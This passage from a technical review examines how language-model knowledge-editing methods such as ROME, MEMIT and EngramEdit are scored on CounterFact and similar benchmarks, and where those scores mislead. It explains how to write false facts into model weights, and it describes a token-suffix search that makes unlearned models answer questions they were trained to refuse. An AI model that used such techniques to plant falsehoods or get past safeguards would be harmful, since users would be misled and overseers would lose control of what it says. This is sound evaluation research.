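CounterFact also relies on Wikidata to decide what is false. Each object in a record has a Wikidata identifier, which distinguishes it from other things with the same name, but the model sees only the name. One record changes the sport of Andreas Ivanschitz, an Austrian footballer, from "soccer" to "football". In most of the world, "football" means soccer, so the supposedly false answer is true.

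Meng and colleagues describe a similar problem with a record that says Frank Jakobsen plays "pastoral". In Wikidata, the word refers to a kind of music, but the prompt doesn't make this clear. After the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote about pastoral landscapes and novels, and GPT-J wrote about Jakobsen grazing livestock in meadows.

Even when the false answer is false, the model may not have given the true answer a higher probability before editing, because no step in the dataset's construction checks this. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of 7,500 test records, and GPT-J did so in 16.3% of 2,000. In these cases, an edit that produces the false answer has not overridden a correct one.

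Meng and colleagues did check the model's knowledge for a different experiment that traced where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They had it complete CounterFact prompts, kept the texts in which it named the right object before any other capitalised word, and sampled 1,000 of them. To study overriding, researchers could filter the editing test in a similar way, though each model would then be tested on different facts. COUNTER, a later collection, addresses the problem more directly with false facts that contradict the model's own beliefs.

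## How overriding is scored, and what the scores miss

CounterFact's main scores don't require the model to write an answer. After an edit, a researcher looks up the probabilities that the model gives to the original answer o and the new answer o*, and checks which is higher. Meng and colleagues calculate three scores this way:

- Efficacy score (ES) = share of rewriting prompts where P(o*) > P(o)
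- Paraphrase score (PS) = share of paraphrase prompts where P(o*) > P(o)
- Neighbourhood score (NS) = share of neighbourhood prompts where P(o) > P(o*)

The neighbourhood score reverses the comparison because the neighbouring subjects should keep the original answer. Each score also has a magnitude version, which averages the difference between the two probabilities. Efficacy magnitude is the mean of P(o*) − P(o) over the rewriting prompts, and paraphrase magnitude is the same mean over the paraphrases. Neighbourhood magnitude is the mean of P(o) − P(o*) over the prompts about neighbouring subjects.

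Researchers still use these scores, though not always in the same form. *MetaKE* (2026) compares the probabilities of the two answers, whereas *Moir* (2026) compares their average probabilities per token. The choice can decide whether an edit passes. Suppose the new answer is one token with a probability of 0.4, and the original is two tokens with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9. The original answer as a whole has a probability of 0.27, which is lower than 0.4, so the edit passes. But the original averages 0.6 per token, so the edit fails if averages are compared.

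### The combined score and the unedited baseline

A method could get a perfect efficacy score by making the model say "Rome" about everything, so Meng and colleagues combine the three scores in a harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS)

GPT-2 XL scores 22.2, 24.7 and 78.1 before any editing, which gives

S = 3 / (0.0450 + 0.0405 + 0.0128) = 30.5

The ordinary average would be 41.7. The harmonic mean is lower because the lowest of the three scores affects it most. One method that Meng and colleagues tested scored 100 for efficacy and 97.0 for paraphrases but only 5.5 for neighbourhood prompts. Its ordinary average is 67.5, but its harmonic mean is 14.9, about half that of the unedited model.

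Before editing, GPT-2 XL already prefers the false answer in 22.2% of records, which gives it an efficacy score of 22.2. A method that scores 100 has therefore reversed the model's preference in only 77.8% of records.

The neighbourhood score also needs to be compared with its value before editing. Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 78.1, so a score of 75 after editing is a drop of about three points, and most of the errors were already there.

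*Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an efficacy score of 6.7 for the unedited 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. This newer model prefers the true answer far more often than GPT-2 XL does, so a high score after editing is better evidence that the new fact overrode what the model already knew.

### Passing without an override

The efficacy score records only which of two answers is more probable. Here are three invented results for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in", after an edit that should change Paris to Rome:

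| Edit | P(Rome) | P(Paris) | Efficacy | What the model is likely to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.41 | 0.38 | Success | Rome or Paris, about equally often |
| B | 0.03 | 0.01 | Success | Something else, such as "France" |
| C | 0.45 | 0.50 | Failure | Rome or Paris, about equally often |

If the model chooses its words at random according to their probabilities, it will still write "Paris" 38 times out of 100 after edit A. Edits A and C have nearly the same effect, but only one passes. After edit B, the model may still place the tower in France, which suggests that it has kept the original fact.

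The magnitude score would show that edit A succeeds by only three percentage points. It is less useful for edit B, because a gap of two points could separate two improbable answers or two probable ones. Cases like edit B may be common in CounterFact. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the true answer a probability only 4.8 percentage points higher than the false one on average, so in many records it may have given little probability to either.

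### Fluency and consistency

Meng and colleagues also have the edited model write longer texts and score them in two ways. The fluency score measures how varied the wording is. For word pairs, it is the entropy

−Σ f(k) log₂ f(k),

where f(k) is the share of all the pairs in the text that are the pair k. A text with eight different pairs, each used once, has an entropy of 3 bits. A text that only repeats "medicine medicine medicine" has a single pair and an entropy of zero. The final score is a weighted average of the values for pairs and triples of words.

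The fluency score detects repetition but not much else. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models that had received 50 different edits, either through ROME or through a restricted kind of fine-tuning. They tended to find ROME's texts less fluent, though ROME's fluency score was slightly higher (621.9 against 621.4).

The consistency score compares the generated text with Wikipedia articles about subjects for which the new answer is true. Software gives each word in a text a weight, which is higher if the word is frequent in that text but rare in others, and then measures how similar the two sets of weights are. Texts whose words have the same relative weights would score 100, and texts with no words in common would score zero. In practice the range is narrow, with unedited GPT-2 XL scoring 31.9 and the best editing method raising this to only 41.9.

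### What teacher forcing gives away

Many later papers replace the comparison of two answers with a token-by-token test. The tester gives the model the question followed by the correct answer and checks, at each position in the answer, whether the model's most probable next token is the correct one. This is called teacher forcing because the model always continues from the correct tokens rather than its own.

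For example, one test question asks who the photographer Grete Stern married, and the answer is Horacio Coppola. Suppose that each name is one token and the model's first choice is "Walter". Under teacher forcing, the tester marks this wrong but then supplies "Horacio", which makes "Coppola" much easier to predict. If the model predicts "Coppola", it gets half the marks, even though its own answer would have started with "Walter". Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer, so the tester ignores anything the model would have added after "Coppola".

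Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this procedure with a more realistic one. They put instructions before the question, let the model write until it stopped, and had another language model judge the answer. They also built a dataset, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three existing question-answering datasets, and tested each model only on questions it had answered wrongly before the edit.

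On QAEdit, six editing methods applied to Llama 2 succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. Scores on the older datasets also fell, so the new questions were not the main reason for the drop. Across three models, average success on CounterFact's rewriting prompts fell from 96.5% to 55.7%, and on its paraphrases from 40.5% to 28.3%.

Yang and colleagues then changed parts of the procedure separately, using Llama 3 and 3,000 QAEdit questions. These are the average scores for five editing methods as each change is added to the ones above it:

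| Procedure | Question alone | Question with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 97% | 80% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 93% | 61% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 91% | 54% |
| Model writes until it stops | 30% | 34% |

Removing teacher forcing lowers the score by 19 points when the question comes with instructions, but by only four when the question appears alone. With the question alone, the largest drop, 61 points, comes from letting the model continue past the length of the correct answer.

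Some of this extra text contradicts the answer. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, correctly began with "April 1st" but then added that this "ends at noon on April 2nd". In other cases, the model repeated itself. For example, when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, it wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over.

A model that can't stop after the right answer isn't much use, but its failure to stop doesn't mean it kept the old answer. So 38.5% probably understates how often the new answer replaced the old one, while 96% overstates it.

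*KLOD* (2026), a paper on limiting the side effects of edits, still scores edits by the older procedure, using teacher forcing and the share of matching tokens.

### The choice of test can change which method wins

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) scored the same edited models in three ways. The multiple-choice test is CounterFact's own comparison of two answers. The top-token test gives credit for each token of the expected answer that the model ranks first. In the generation test, the model writes 20 tokens and software searches them for the expected answer.

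They made 16 edits at a time to GPT-J and tested it on 2,048 CounterFact records:

| Method | Multiple choice | Generation | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, which changes weights in several layers | 86.6% | 46.2% | 31.2% |
| New facts placed in the prompt | 79.4% | 51.1% | 39.1% |
| Search for relevant facts to place in the prompt | 80.0% | 50.5% | 36.5% |
| LoRA adapter | 68.8% | 44.2% | 35.6% |
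| No edit | 61.4% | 20.0% | 9.5% |

MEMIT ranks first by multiple choice, third by generation and last by top token. A researcher who used only CounterFact's own scoring would therefore rank a different method first than one who read the models' output.

The unedited model's 61.4% presumably comes from the neighbourhood prompts, where it should keep its original answer. The score drops to 20% when the model has to write its answer, which suggests that many CounterFact prompts don't elicit a clear answer even from an unedited model. The experiment tested only GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, which are old and fairly weak, so the gap may be smaller for current models.

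Searching generated text for the expected answer can produce false matches. Given the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", with Rome as the expected answer, the model wrote about De Gasperi's time in parliament and then, in a new paragraph, that he was born in Rome. The software counted this as a success. False matches became more common once the text was longer than about 30 tokens. On a small sample of CounterFact answers, the software agreed with human raters 91.7% of the time, and a language model acting as judge agreed with them 95.5% of the time.

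### From a question to a sentence

A method can also pass because the test uses the same format as the edit. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited facts from zsRE, which are phrased as questions, and then tested the same facts with sentences for the model to complete. About 70% of the edits that worked for the question failed for the sentence.

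In one example, ROME edited GPT-2 XL to change Martha Neumark's birth year to 1904. The model gave 1904 when asked for her birth year, but it completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with "April 15, 1869". In another, an edit changed where Herb Pomeroy studied to Harvard, but the model completed a sentence about him by saying he studied at Oxford.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that editing in question form may teach a model to answer a question without changing the fact it uses when writing. The experiment with invented capitals suggests another explanation, because there the weights held the fact but the model failed to recall it in the new format. Under either explanation, the new answer has not replaced the old one in other formats.

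They chose CounterFact, which uses unfinished sentences, for their other experiments. This only partly avoids the problem, because a paraphrase score doesn't measure whether the model would give the new answer to a question.

### Damage outside the neighbourhood

The neighbourhood score can miss damage even on the prompts it covers. If an edit lowers the model's probability that the Louvre is in Paris from 0.90 to 0.45 and raises its probability for Rome to 0.40, the prompt still counts as unchanged.

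*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) makes the test harder by putting the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt. After an edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, the model receives the statement that her mother tongue is English, followed by the prompt "The native language of Montesquieu is". This checks whether mentioning the edited fact is enough to make the model give the new answer for someone else.

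Editing can also make the new answer too probable wherever the edited subject or relation appears. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) measured this with questions for which the new answer made no sense. GPT-J gave the new answer an average probability of 0.27% before editing and 41.03% after editing with ROME. Efficacy and paraphrase scores can't reveal this problem, because the new answer is correct for all their prompts.

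*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) uses negation for a similar purpose. After the Darrieux edit, models that completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English" also gave "English" when the sentence ended in "is not". The paper takes this as a sign that edits create a shortcut from the subject to the new answer. The warning is fair, but the result is evidence against editing only if the unedited model handles negation better. If the model would have completed the negated sentence with "French" before the edit, it already had the same fault.

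Liu and colleagues try to test edited models beyond any fixed list of prompts. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. They add random noise to the embeddings of a CounterFact prompt's subject, its relation or the whole prompt. They then run the result through both the original and the edited model and measure how similar the two final hidden states are. A score of 100 means the states point in the same direction. The test doesn't require correct answers, so researchers can produce as many test cases as they like. Liu and colleagues made 6,000 from 2,000 prompts.

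On GPT-2 XL, a method with an efficacy score of 99.6 scored 67.7 on this test. Liu and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks may overestimate how robust editing methods are. But the two numbers are not comparable, since 67.7 is not a percentage of correct answers, and a hidden state can shift without changing what the model writes. The noisy embeddings also don't correspond to any text a user could type.

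The new test and the neighbourhood score rank editing methods by damage in nearly the same order. Their rankings of the six methods are identical for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and on Llama 3 only one method changes place relative to the others. So the neighbourhood prompts seem to be a reasonable guide to which method is more precise, even though they test only a small part of what an edit can disturb.

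### False facts or real errors?

People mostly want to edit models to correct mistakes and update old information. CounterFact instead replaces something true that the model often knows with something false. A method might be good at one task and bad at the other, because a correction usually fits the rest of what the model has learned, while a falsehood conflicts with it. The subjects may differ too, since models make more mistakes about obscure people and places than about famous ones.

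In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built HalluEditBench, a benchmark of real errors. They turned facts from Wikidata into questions, put them to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and kept the questions each model got wrong. This left between 12,619 and 14,366 errors per model, from which they sampled about 2,000. Every model therefore has an efficacy score of zero before editing, whereas Llama 2 had scored between 37% and 61% on three older datasets of true facts.

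The stricter starting point lowered the score of one form of fine-tuning from almost 100% on the older datasets to about 60% on HalluEditBench with two of the three models.

HalluEditBench also tests whether an edit spoils other facts about the same subject. CounterFact doesn't test for this, because its neighbourhood prompts are always about other subjects. If an edit changes OpenAI's chief scientist, for example, HalluEditBench checks whether the model still gives the same answer about the company's chief executive. On Llama 3 and Mistral, five of the seven methods kept fewer than 40% of such answers unchanged.

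*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduced WikiBigEdit, a benchmark closer to real use. It contains 506,035 question-answer pairs built from changes between successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024. Methods that edit selected weights broke down within the first few hundred updates. Over the whole set, looking up stored facts worked best, followed by training adapters and merging them after each round.

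These conditions are realistic, but they make it harder to tell whether anything has been overridden. Models could already answer about 18% of the WikiBigEdit questions. Many of the others concern facts that are new to Wikidata but not to the world, such as who supervised the medieval scholar Omar Khayyám. A model that has never learned this has no old answer to replace. The breakdown after hundreds of updates is also a separate problem from whether a single new fact can override what the model already knows.

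A model is much less likely to already know a false fact than a true one, so false facts make it easier to tell whether an answer came from the edit. Meng and colleagues chose facts that the model "would not have [...] observed in pretraining" for this reason. With true facts, checking beforehand that the model gets a question wrong only partly rules out prior knowledge. Huang and colleagues found that models which failed the original question sometimes gave the right answer when the wording changed, before any edit. If an edited model then answers a reworded question correctly, it may be using the edit or what it already knew.

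Unedited GPT-2 XL has an efficacy score of 22.2, which shows that a model may prefer a false answer even before any edit. Researchers therefore need to check false facts as carefully as Huang and colleagues checked real errors.

It is also unclear whether false facts are harder to teach than true ones. In the realistic tests by Yang and colleagues, the average success rate for the edited prompt was 55.7% on CounterFact, compared with 43.8% on zsRE and 38.9% on QAEdit, where the new answers are true. For reworded prompts, the rate was 28.3% on CounterFact, 40.0% on zsRE and 35.1% on QAEdit. CounterFact's short answers may raise its score on the edited prompt, and the unrelated sentences before its reworded prompts may lower its score on those. Because the datasets differ in so many ways, a CounterFact score is a poor guide to how often the same method would correct a real mistake.

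## Overriding facts by editing the weights directly

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method Meng and colleagues published with CounterFact, changes a fact by editing one weight matrix. To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it finds the pattern that the tower's name produces inside the model and alters the matrix so that this pattern leads to Rome. An edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics processor.

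### Choosing where to edit

Meng and colleagues used a technique they call causal tracing to find where to edit the model. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded the hidden states that led to "Seattle". They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which made the landmark hard for the model to identify. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored some of the recorded states, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" returned.

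Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the output of ten neighbouring MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring the attention output at the same token recovered only 1.6. The MLP effect was strongest in the middle layers, so Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the end of its name. ROME edits layer 18 of the 48 layers in GPT-2 XL.

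### The key, the value and the update

ROME changes only the second matrix of an MLP, W in the formula Wσ(W₁x), and treats it as a key-value memory. The key is k = σ(W₁x), and its value is v = Wk. If the columns of K are all the keys the model has learned and the columns of V are their values, W is the matrix that brings WK as close as possible to V.

Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome takes three steps:

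1. Find the key. Run short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower" through the model, record the key at the last token of the name each time, and take the average, k*. Without the random texts, ROME's combined score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.
2. Find the value. Replace the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector, and adjust the vector until the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". The result is v*. The weights don't change during this search, which takes at most 20 rounds.
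3. Write the new pair into the matrix, so that k* now produces v*.

The search in the second step minimises the sum of two terms:

average of −log P(Rome | random text + prompt) + KL

The first term falls as Rome becomes more probable. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's predictions after "The Eiffel Tower is a" have changed. It discourages solutions that make Rome more probable by changing what kind of thing the model represents the tower as, such as an Italian restaurant.

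For the third step, ROME looks for the matrix Ŵ that satisfies Ŵk* = v* exactly and otherwise keeps ŴK as close to V as it can. This problem has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The vector v* − Wk* is the difference between the target value and the value the matrix W currently produces for the key k*. The matrix C = KKᵀ describes which directions ordinary keys tend to point in, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 keys recorded on Wikipedia text. The update is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank one, which is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

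### How an edit spreads to similar subjects

A two-dimensional example shows what the update does to other keys. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so each key's value is the key itself. Let the Eiffel Tower's key be (1, 0) and the new value (0, 1). The gap is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0) and adding the identity gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

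| Key | Value before | Value after | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.6), a similar subject | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | 0.8 |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

If the key for the Louvre is (0.8, 0.6), the Louvre's value moves by (−0.8, 0.8), which is 0.8 times the change that ROME intended for the tower alone. Bleedover arises from shifts like this one, but whether the model then also puts the Louvre in Rome depends on how much of the shift the later layers can absorb.

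In general, a key k receives this share of the change:

share = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C is meant to reduce the damage. Suppose the edited key is (0.8, 0.6) and the neighbour's is (1, 0). If C is the identity matrix, the neighbour again receives 0.8 of the change. If ordinary text uses the first direction much more than the second, C might instead have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then C⁻¹k* = (0.2, 0.6), and the neighbour's share falls to 0.2/0.52, or about 0.38, because the formula shifts the edit towards the direction that ordinary text uses less. The share reaches zero only if the neighbour's key is orthogonal to C⁻¹k*.

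### The first CounterFact results

Meng and colleagues tested ROME in 2022 on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 with GPT-J, making one edit at a time. They compared it with fine-tuning of a single MLP layer, a constrained version that limits how far each weight can move, and MEND, a hypernetwork that converts a training signal into a weight change. Each cell gives the efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores in that order:

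| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 / 24.7 / 78.1 | 16.3 / 18.6 / 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 / 87.9 / 40.4 | 100.0 / 96.6 / 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 / 48.7 / 70.3 | 99.6 / 47.9 / 78.6 |
| MEND | 99.1 / 65.4 / 37.9 | 97.4 / 53.6 / 53.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 / 96.4 / 75.4 | 99.9 / 99.1 / 78.9 |

Every method almost always succeeded on the edited prompt, so efficacy alone couldn't distinguish them. Meng and colleagues found two kinds of failure in the other scores. Constrained fine-tuning failed to generalise to about half the paraphrases, for which the model still preferred the original answer. Plain fine-tuning changed answers about other subjects, and on GPT-J it made the model prefer the false answer for nearly nine in ten neighbourhood prompts. MEND had both problems. ROME largely avoided them, but it lowered the neighbourhood score by three to four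 points.

Even ROME's edits were weaker when the prompt was paraphrased. On GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the original answer's by an average of 97.9 percentage points for the edited prompt, but 62.7 points for paraphrases.

Longer texts also showed side effects that the three scores don't measure. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the generated text described the game as a standard Microsoft had used for years for Microsoft Office. After constrained fine-tuning moved Liberty Island to Scotland, the text described the island as a university campus. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift. ROME's second term is meant to prevent it but seems to work only some of the time. GPT-J, the larger model, was less prone to it.

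### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's results as confirmation that middle MLP layers store facts. Causal tracing had pointed to the last subject token in those layers, and edits generalised best there too. But both findings are averages over many facts. If edits work because they reach the stored fact, the two results should also match for individual facts. For example, a fact that tracing places in layer 6 should be easier to edit in that layer than a fact that tracing places in layer 20.

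Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact separately, used ROME to edit it at nine different layers, and measured success as the share of the possible improvement:

rewrite score = (P(o*) after − P(o*) before) / (1 − P(o*) before)

An edit that raises the false answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well where tracing found more of the fact. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor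 MEMIT edit.

A ceiling effect may partly account for the missing correlation. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, models and measures of success. The high scores are also a problem for the original inference, because an edit that works nearly as well in layer 1 as in layer 25 can't show which layer held the fact.

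They could find a link between tracing results and editing success only by changing the task. In one variant, the editor had to make GPT-J give the true answer despite noise in the subject's tokens, which closely resembles causal tracing. Success then depended on the tracing results, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using those results to choose the layer.

A likely explanation is that all the layers add to the same hidden state, so a strong enough push towards Rome in one layer can outweigh the other layers' contributions towards Paris. Such an edit would change the answer without removing the original fact from wherever it is stored.

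### Bringing the original answer back

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, looked for prompts that make an edited model return to its original answer. They call an edit superficial if it passes the normal test but fails when certain text comes first. They tried three kinds of text:

- a Wikipedia summary, up to three sentences long, of the original answer
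- the original answer repeated, as in "Apple" ten times before "Tim Cook is employed by"
- a question that names the original answer, such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"

Besides ROME, the editors included MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers so that it can make many edits at once, and AlphaEdit, which confines each change to directions that leave a sample of other facts alone. In the two-dimensional example, AlphaEdit would aim to treat every fact in its sample like the key (0, 1). All three had an efficacy score of 100% on these facts with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. This is how often the original answer came back:

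| Text before the prompt | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia summary | 55.0% | 52.8% | 72.5% |
| Repeated answer | 61.7% | 40.2% | 68.2% |
| Question | 38.4% | 37.2% | 34.5% |

The weakness persisted in a larger model. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the question alone brought back the original answer after 68.5% of ROME's edits and 66.3% of MEMIT's.

These percentages must be higher than the failure rate for edits in general, which Xie and colleagues don't report. Their CounterFact test includes only the 1,011 prompts that had already brought back the original answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. AlphaEdit wasn't used to select the prompts, but it still did worse than ROME on two of the three kinds of text.

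A second difficulty is that all three kinds of text contain the original answer. A model that reads "Apple" ten times may say "Apple" because it copies from the prompt, even if the edit has completely removed Tim Cook's real employer from its weights. Repeating the name of a third company, such as Samsung, would help show whether the model is copying or the original fact remains in its weights. Madrid serves the same purpose when a user challenges the Eiffel Tower's new location.

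Xie and colleagues also took hidden states from a run with the extra text and inserted them into a run without it. Inserting early-layer states at the last token of the subject weakened the new answer but did little to strengthen the original. Inserting later-layer states at the last token of the prompt made the original answer more probable than the new one.

The original answer seemed to enter there through a few attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer. When Xie and colleagues set the output of these heads to zero in a Llama 3 model edited with ROME, the original answer's average probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, while the new answer's rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%. The heads account for part of the reversal. ROME and MEMIT don't change attention weights, and Geva and colleagues found that attention heads store some links between subjects and attributes, so an edit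 to the MLPs could well leave a second copy of the fact in place. But attention heads also copy words from earlier in the prompt, so this experiment fits both explanations.

The same paper has better evidence from unlearning, which aims to remove a fact without replacing it. For each of 50 topics, Xie and colleagues trained a small Llama model to stop answering questions about that topic. They kept questions that the retrained models refused to answer, then used software to search for a string of tokens that would make the model answer when added to the end of the question. The search succeeded for 50 questions across 26 of the topics. Such a string needn't contain the answer, so the model probably still held the information it had refused to give. Training a model to suppress an answer differs from replacing the answer with ROME, but in both cases the model can give the intended response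 to a direct question while keeping the old fact.

### Thousands of edits to one model

Keeping a model up to date would require editing it repeatedly. When researchers tried this with ROME, a single edit sometimes ruined the model. In *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta and Anumanchipalli, 2024), one such model answered "Italy Italy Italy" to a prompt about how to reach a place. It could no longer recall earlier edits, accept new ones or do other language tasks.

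These disabling edits occurred with CounterFact but not with zsRE. CounterFact's false facts may be the cause, since making a model give an improbable answer might require a large change to its weights, but the two datasets also differ in format and answer length.

The actual cause was in the software. Gupta and Anumanchipalli found nothing in ROME's method to explain the enormous weight changes, so they rewrote the program from scratch with the same update formula, and the disabling edits disappeared. On 5,000 CounterFact records, the new version scored 99.8 for efficacy, 97.4 for paraphrases and 74.9 for neighbourhood prompts, almost the same as the original program. The early collapses are therefore weak evidence of how hard false facts are to insert, although some feature of CounterFact did trigger the fault.

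Even without this fault, repeated edits gradually damage the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, used MEMIT to make 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in 20 rounds of 100. The edits and the model's performance on general language tasks both held up for about ten rounds, then rapidly collapsed.

Their explanation starts from the fact that any weight matrix is a sum of simple parts:

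W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction vᵢ (not to be confused with ROME's values) and produces one output direction uᵢ, with a strength σᵢ. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Llama 3's MLP matrices from only the strongest parts, the few that make up 5% of the total strength, the model recovered 62.6% of its performance on the language tasks. Random changes to the strongest directions also did far more harm than equally large changes to the weak ones. As the edits accumulated, the strongest directions turned away from their original positions and were almost at right angles to them by the twentieth round.

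To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues developed REVIVE, a filter that works with existing editors. It splits each proposed update into the same kind of parts and deletes any that read from or write to one of the strongest directions. The edit then has to go through the weaker ones. These are the CounterFact scores for Llama 3 after 10,000 edits, with NSE as an example of an editor designed for long sequences:

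| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.0 | 9.4 | 89.7 |
| MEMIT | 62.3 | 55.0 | 48.1 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 |
| NSE | 77.6 | 44.4 | 86.1 |
| NSE with REVIVE | 98.9 | 92.3 | 65.7 |

With only two answers to compare, a model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 50 on everything, and MEMIT's scores without the filter are close to that. The collapse is obvious on zsRE, where MEMIT's efficacy was 0.08%. REVIVE raised it to 83.5%.

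On the general language tasks, MEMIT's performance was near zero after 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit's collapsed after 8,000. With REVIVE, the editing methods kept an average of 86% of the original performance after 10,000 edits. Zhang and colleagues still found large gains over the unfiltered methods at 20,000 edits, the most they tested.

REVIVE's benefit may not come from protecting the strongest directions, because the filter also limits how much the weights grow. In one layer of GPT-J, a standard measure of the weight matrix's size rose from 106 to 20,947 over 10,000 MEMIT edits without the filter, but only to 163 with it. Earlier studies had linked such growth to collapse.

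REVIVE doesn't solve bleedover either. After 10,000 edits with either editor, the neighbourhood score was at least 24 points below the unedited model's. NSE had a much better neighbourhood score without the filter, but its paraphrase score of 44.4 suggests that this was partly because many of its edits had failed.

### Editing a lookup table instead

Some recent models have a component that looks up information by name, which makes it easier to confine an edit to one subject. DeepSeek researchers introduced the design, called Engram, in January 2026 (Cheng, Zeng and colleagues, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*). At each token, the model looks up a stored vector for each exact short sequence formed by the last few tokens, and feeds these vectors into its layers. Switching off this memory hurts factual recall much more than the ability to use information in the prompt.

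Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, change facts by editing only these stored vectors. Their method has the model reword the edited prompt in several ways, because different wordings can trigger different entries in the table. As in ROME, it then searches for a change at the last token of the subject that makes the model give the new answer. The same change has to work for all the wordings. Finally, it divides the change among the entries that those wordings use, by minimising

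‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

Each row of A marks the entries that one wording uses, and the matching row of B is the change required for that wording. The rows of U are the updates uⱼ to the entries. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short or common sequences because many other prompts contain them.

Suppose the name "Eiffel Tower" uses two entries, "Tower" and "Eiffel Tower", and needs a total change of 1. With penalties of 0.04 for "Tower" and 0.01 for "Eiffel Tower", the best solution changes "Tower" by 0.20 and "Eiffel Tower" by 0.79. The Willis Tower also uses the "Tower" entry, so it receives a change of 0.20, while the Louvre uses neither entry and isn't directly changed.

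Cai and colleagues made 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with this kind of memory:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| MoEEdit, which edits the main network | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning the subject's memory entries | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Even simple fine-tuning of the subject's entries in the lookup table left neighbouring facts almost unchanged, so the protection comes mainly from the table itself. EngramEdit's contribution is making the new answer hold for other wordings too. About 2% of paraphrases used none of the entries changed for their fact, and these accounted for half of the failures. After 5,000 edits, the model kept more than 96% of its average score on six general language tasks.

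CounterFact may overstate how precise this method is, though. An edit to a lookup table is most likely to affect other subjects with similar names, but CounterFact's neighbouring subjects share an answer with the edited subject and seldom share words with it. Over 92% of the new errors on unrelated prompts involved entries that an edit had changed. The method also works only on models that have such a memory, and none of the models in the earlier experiments had one.

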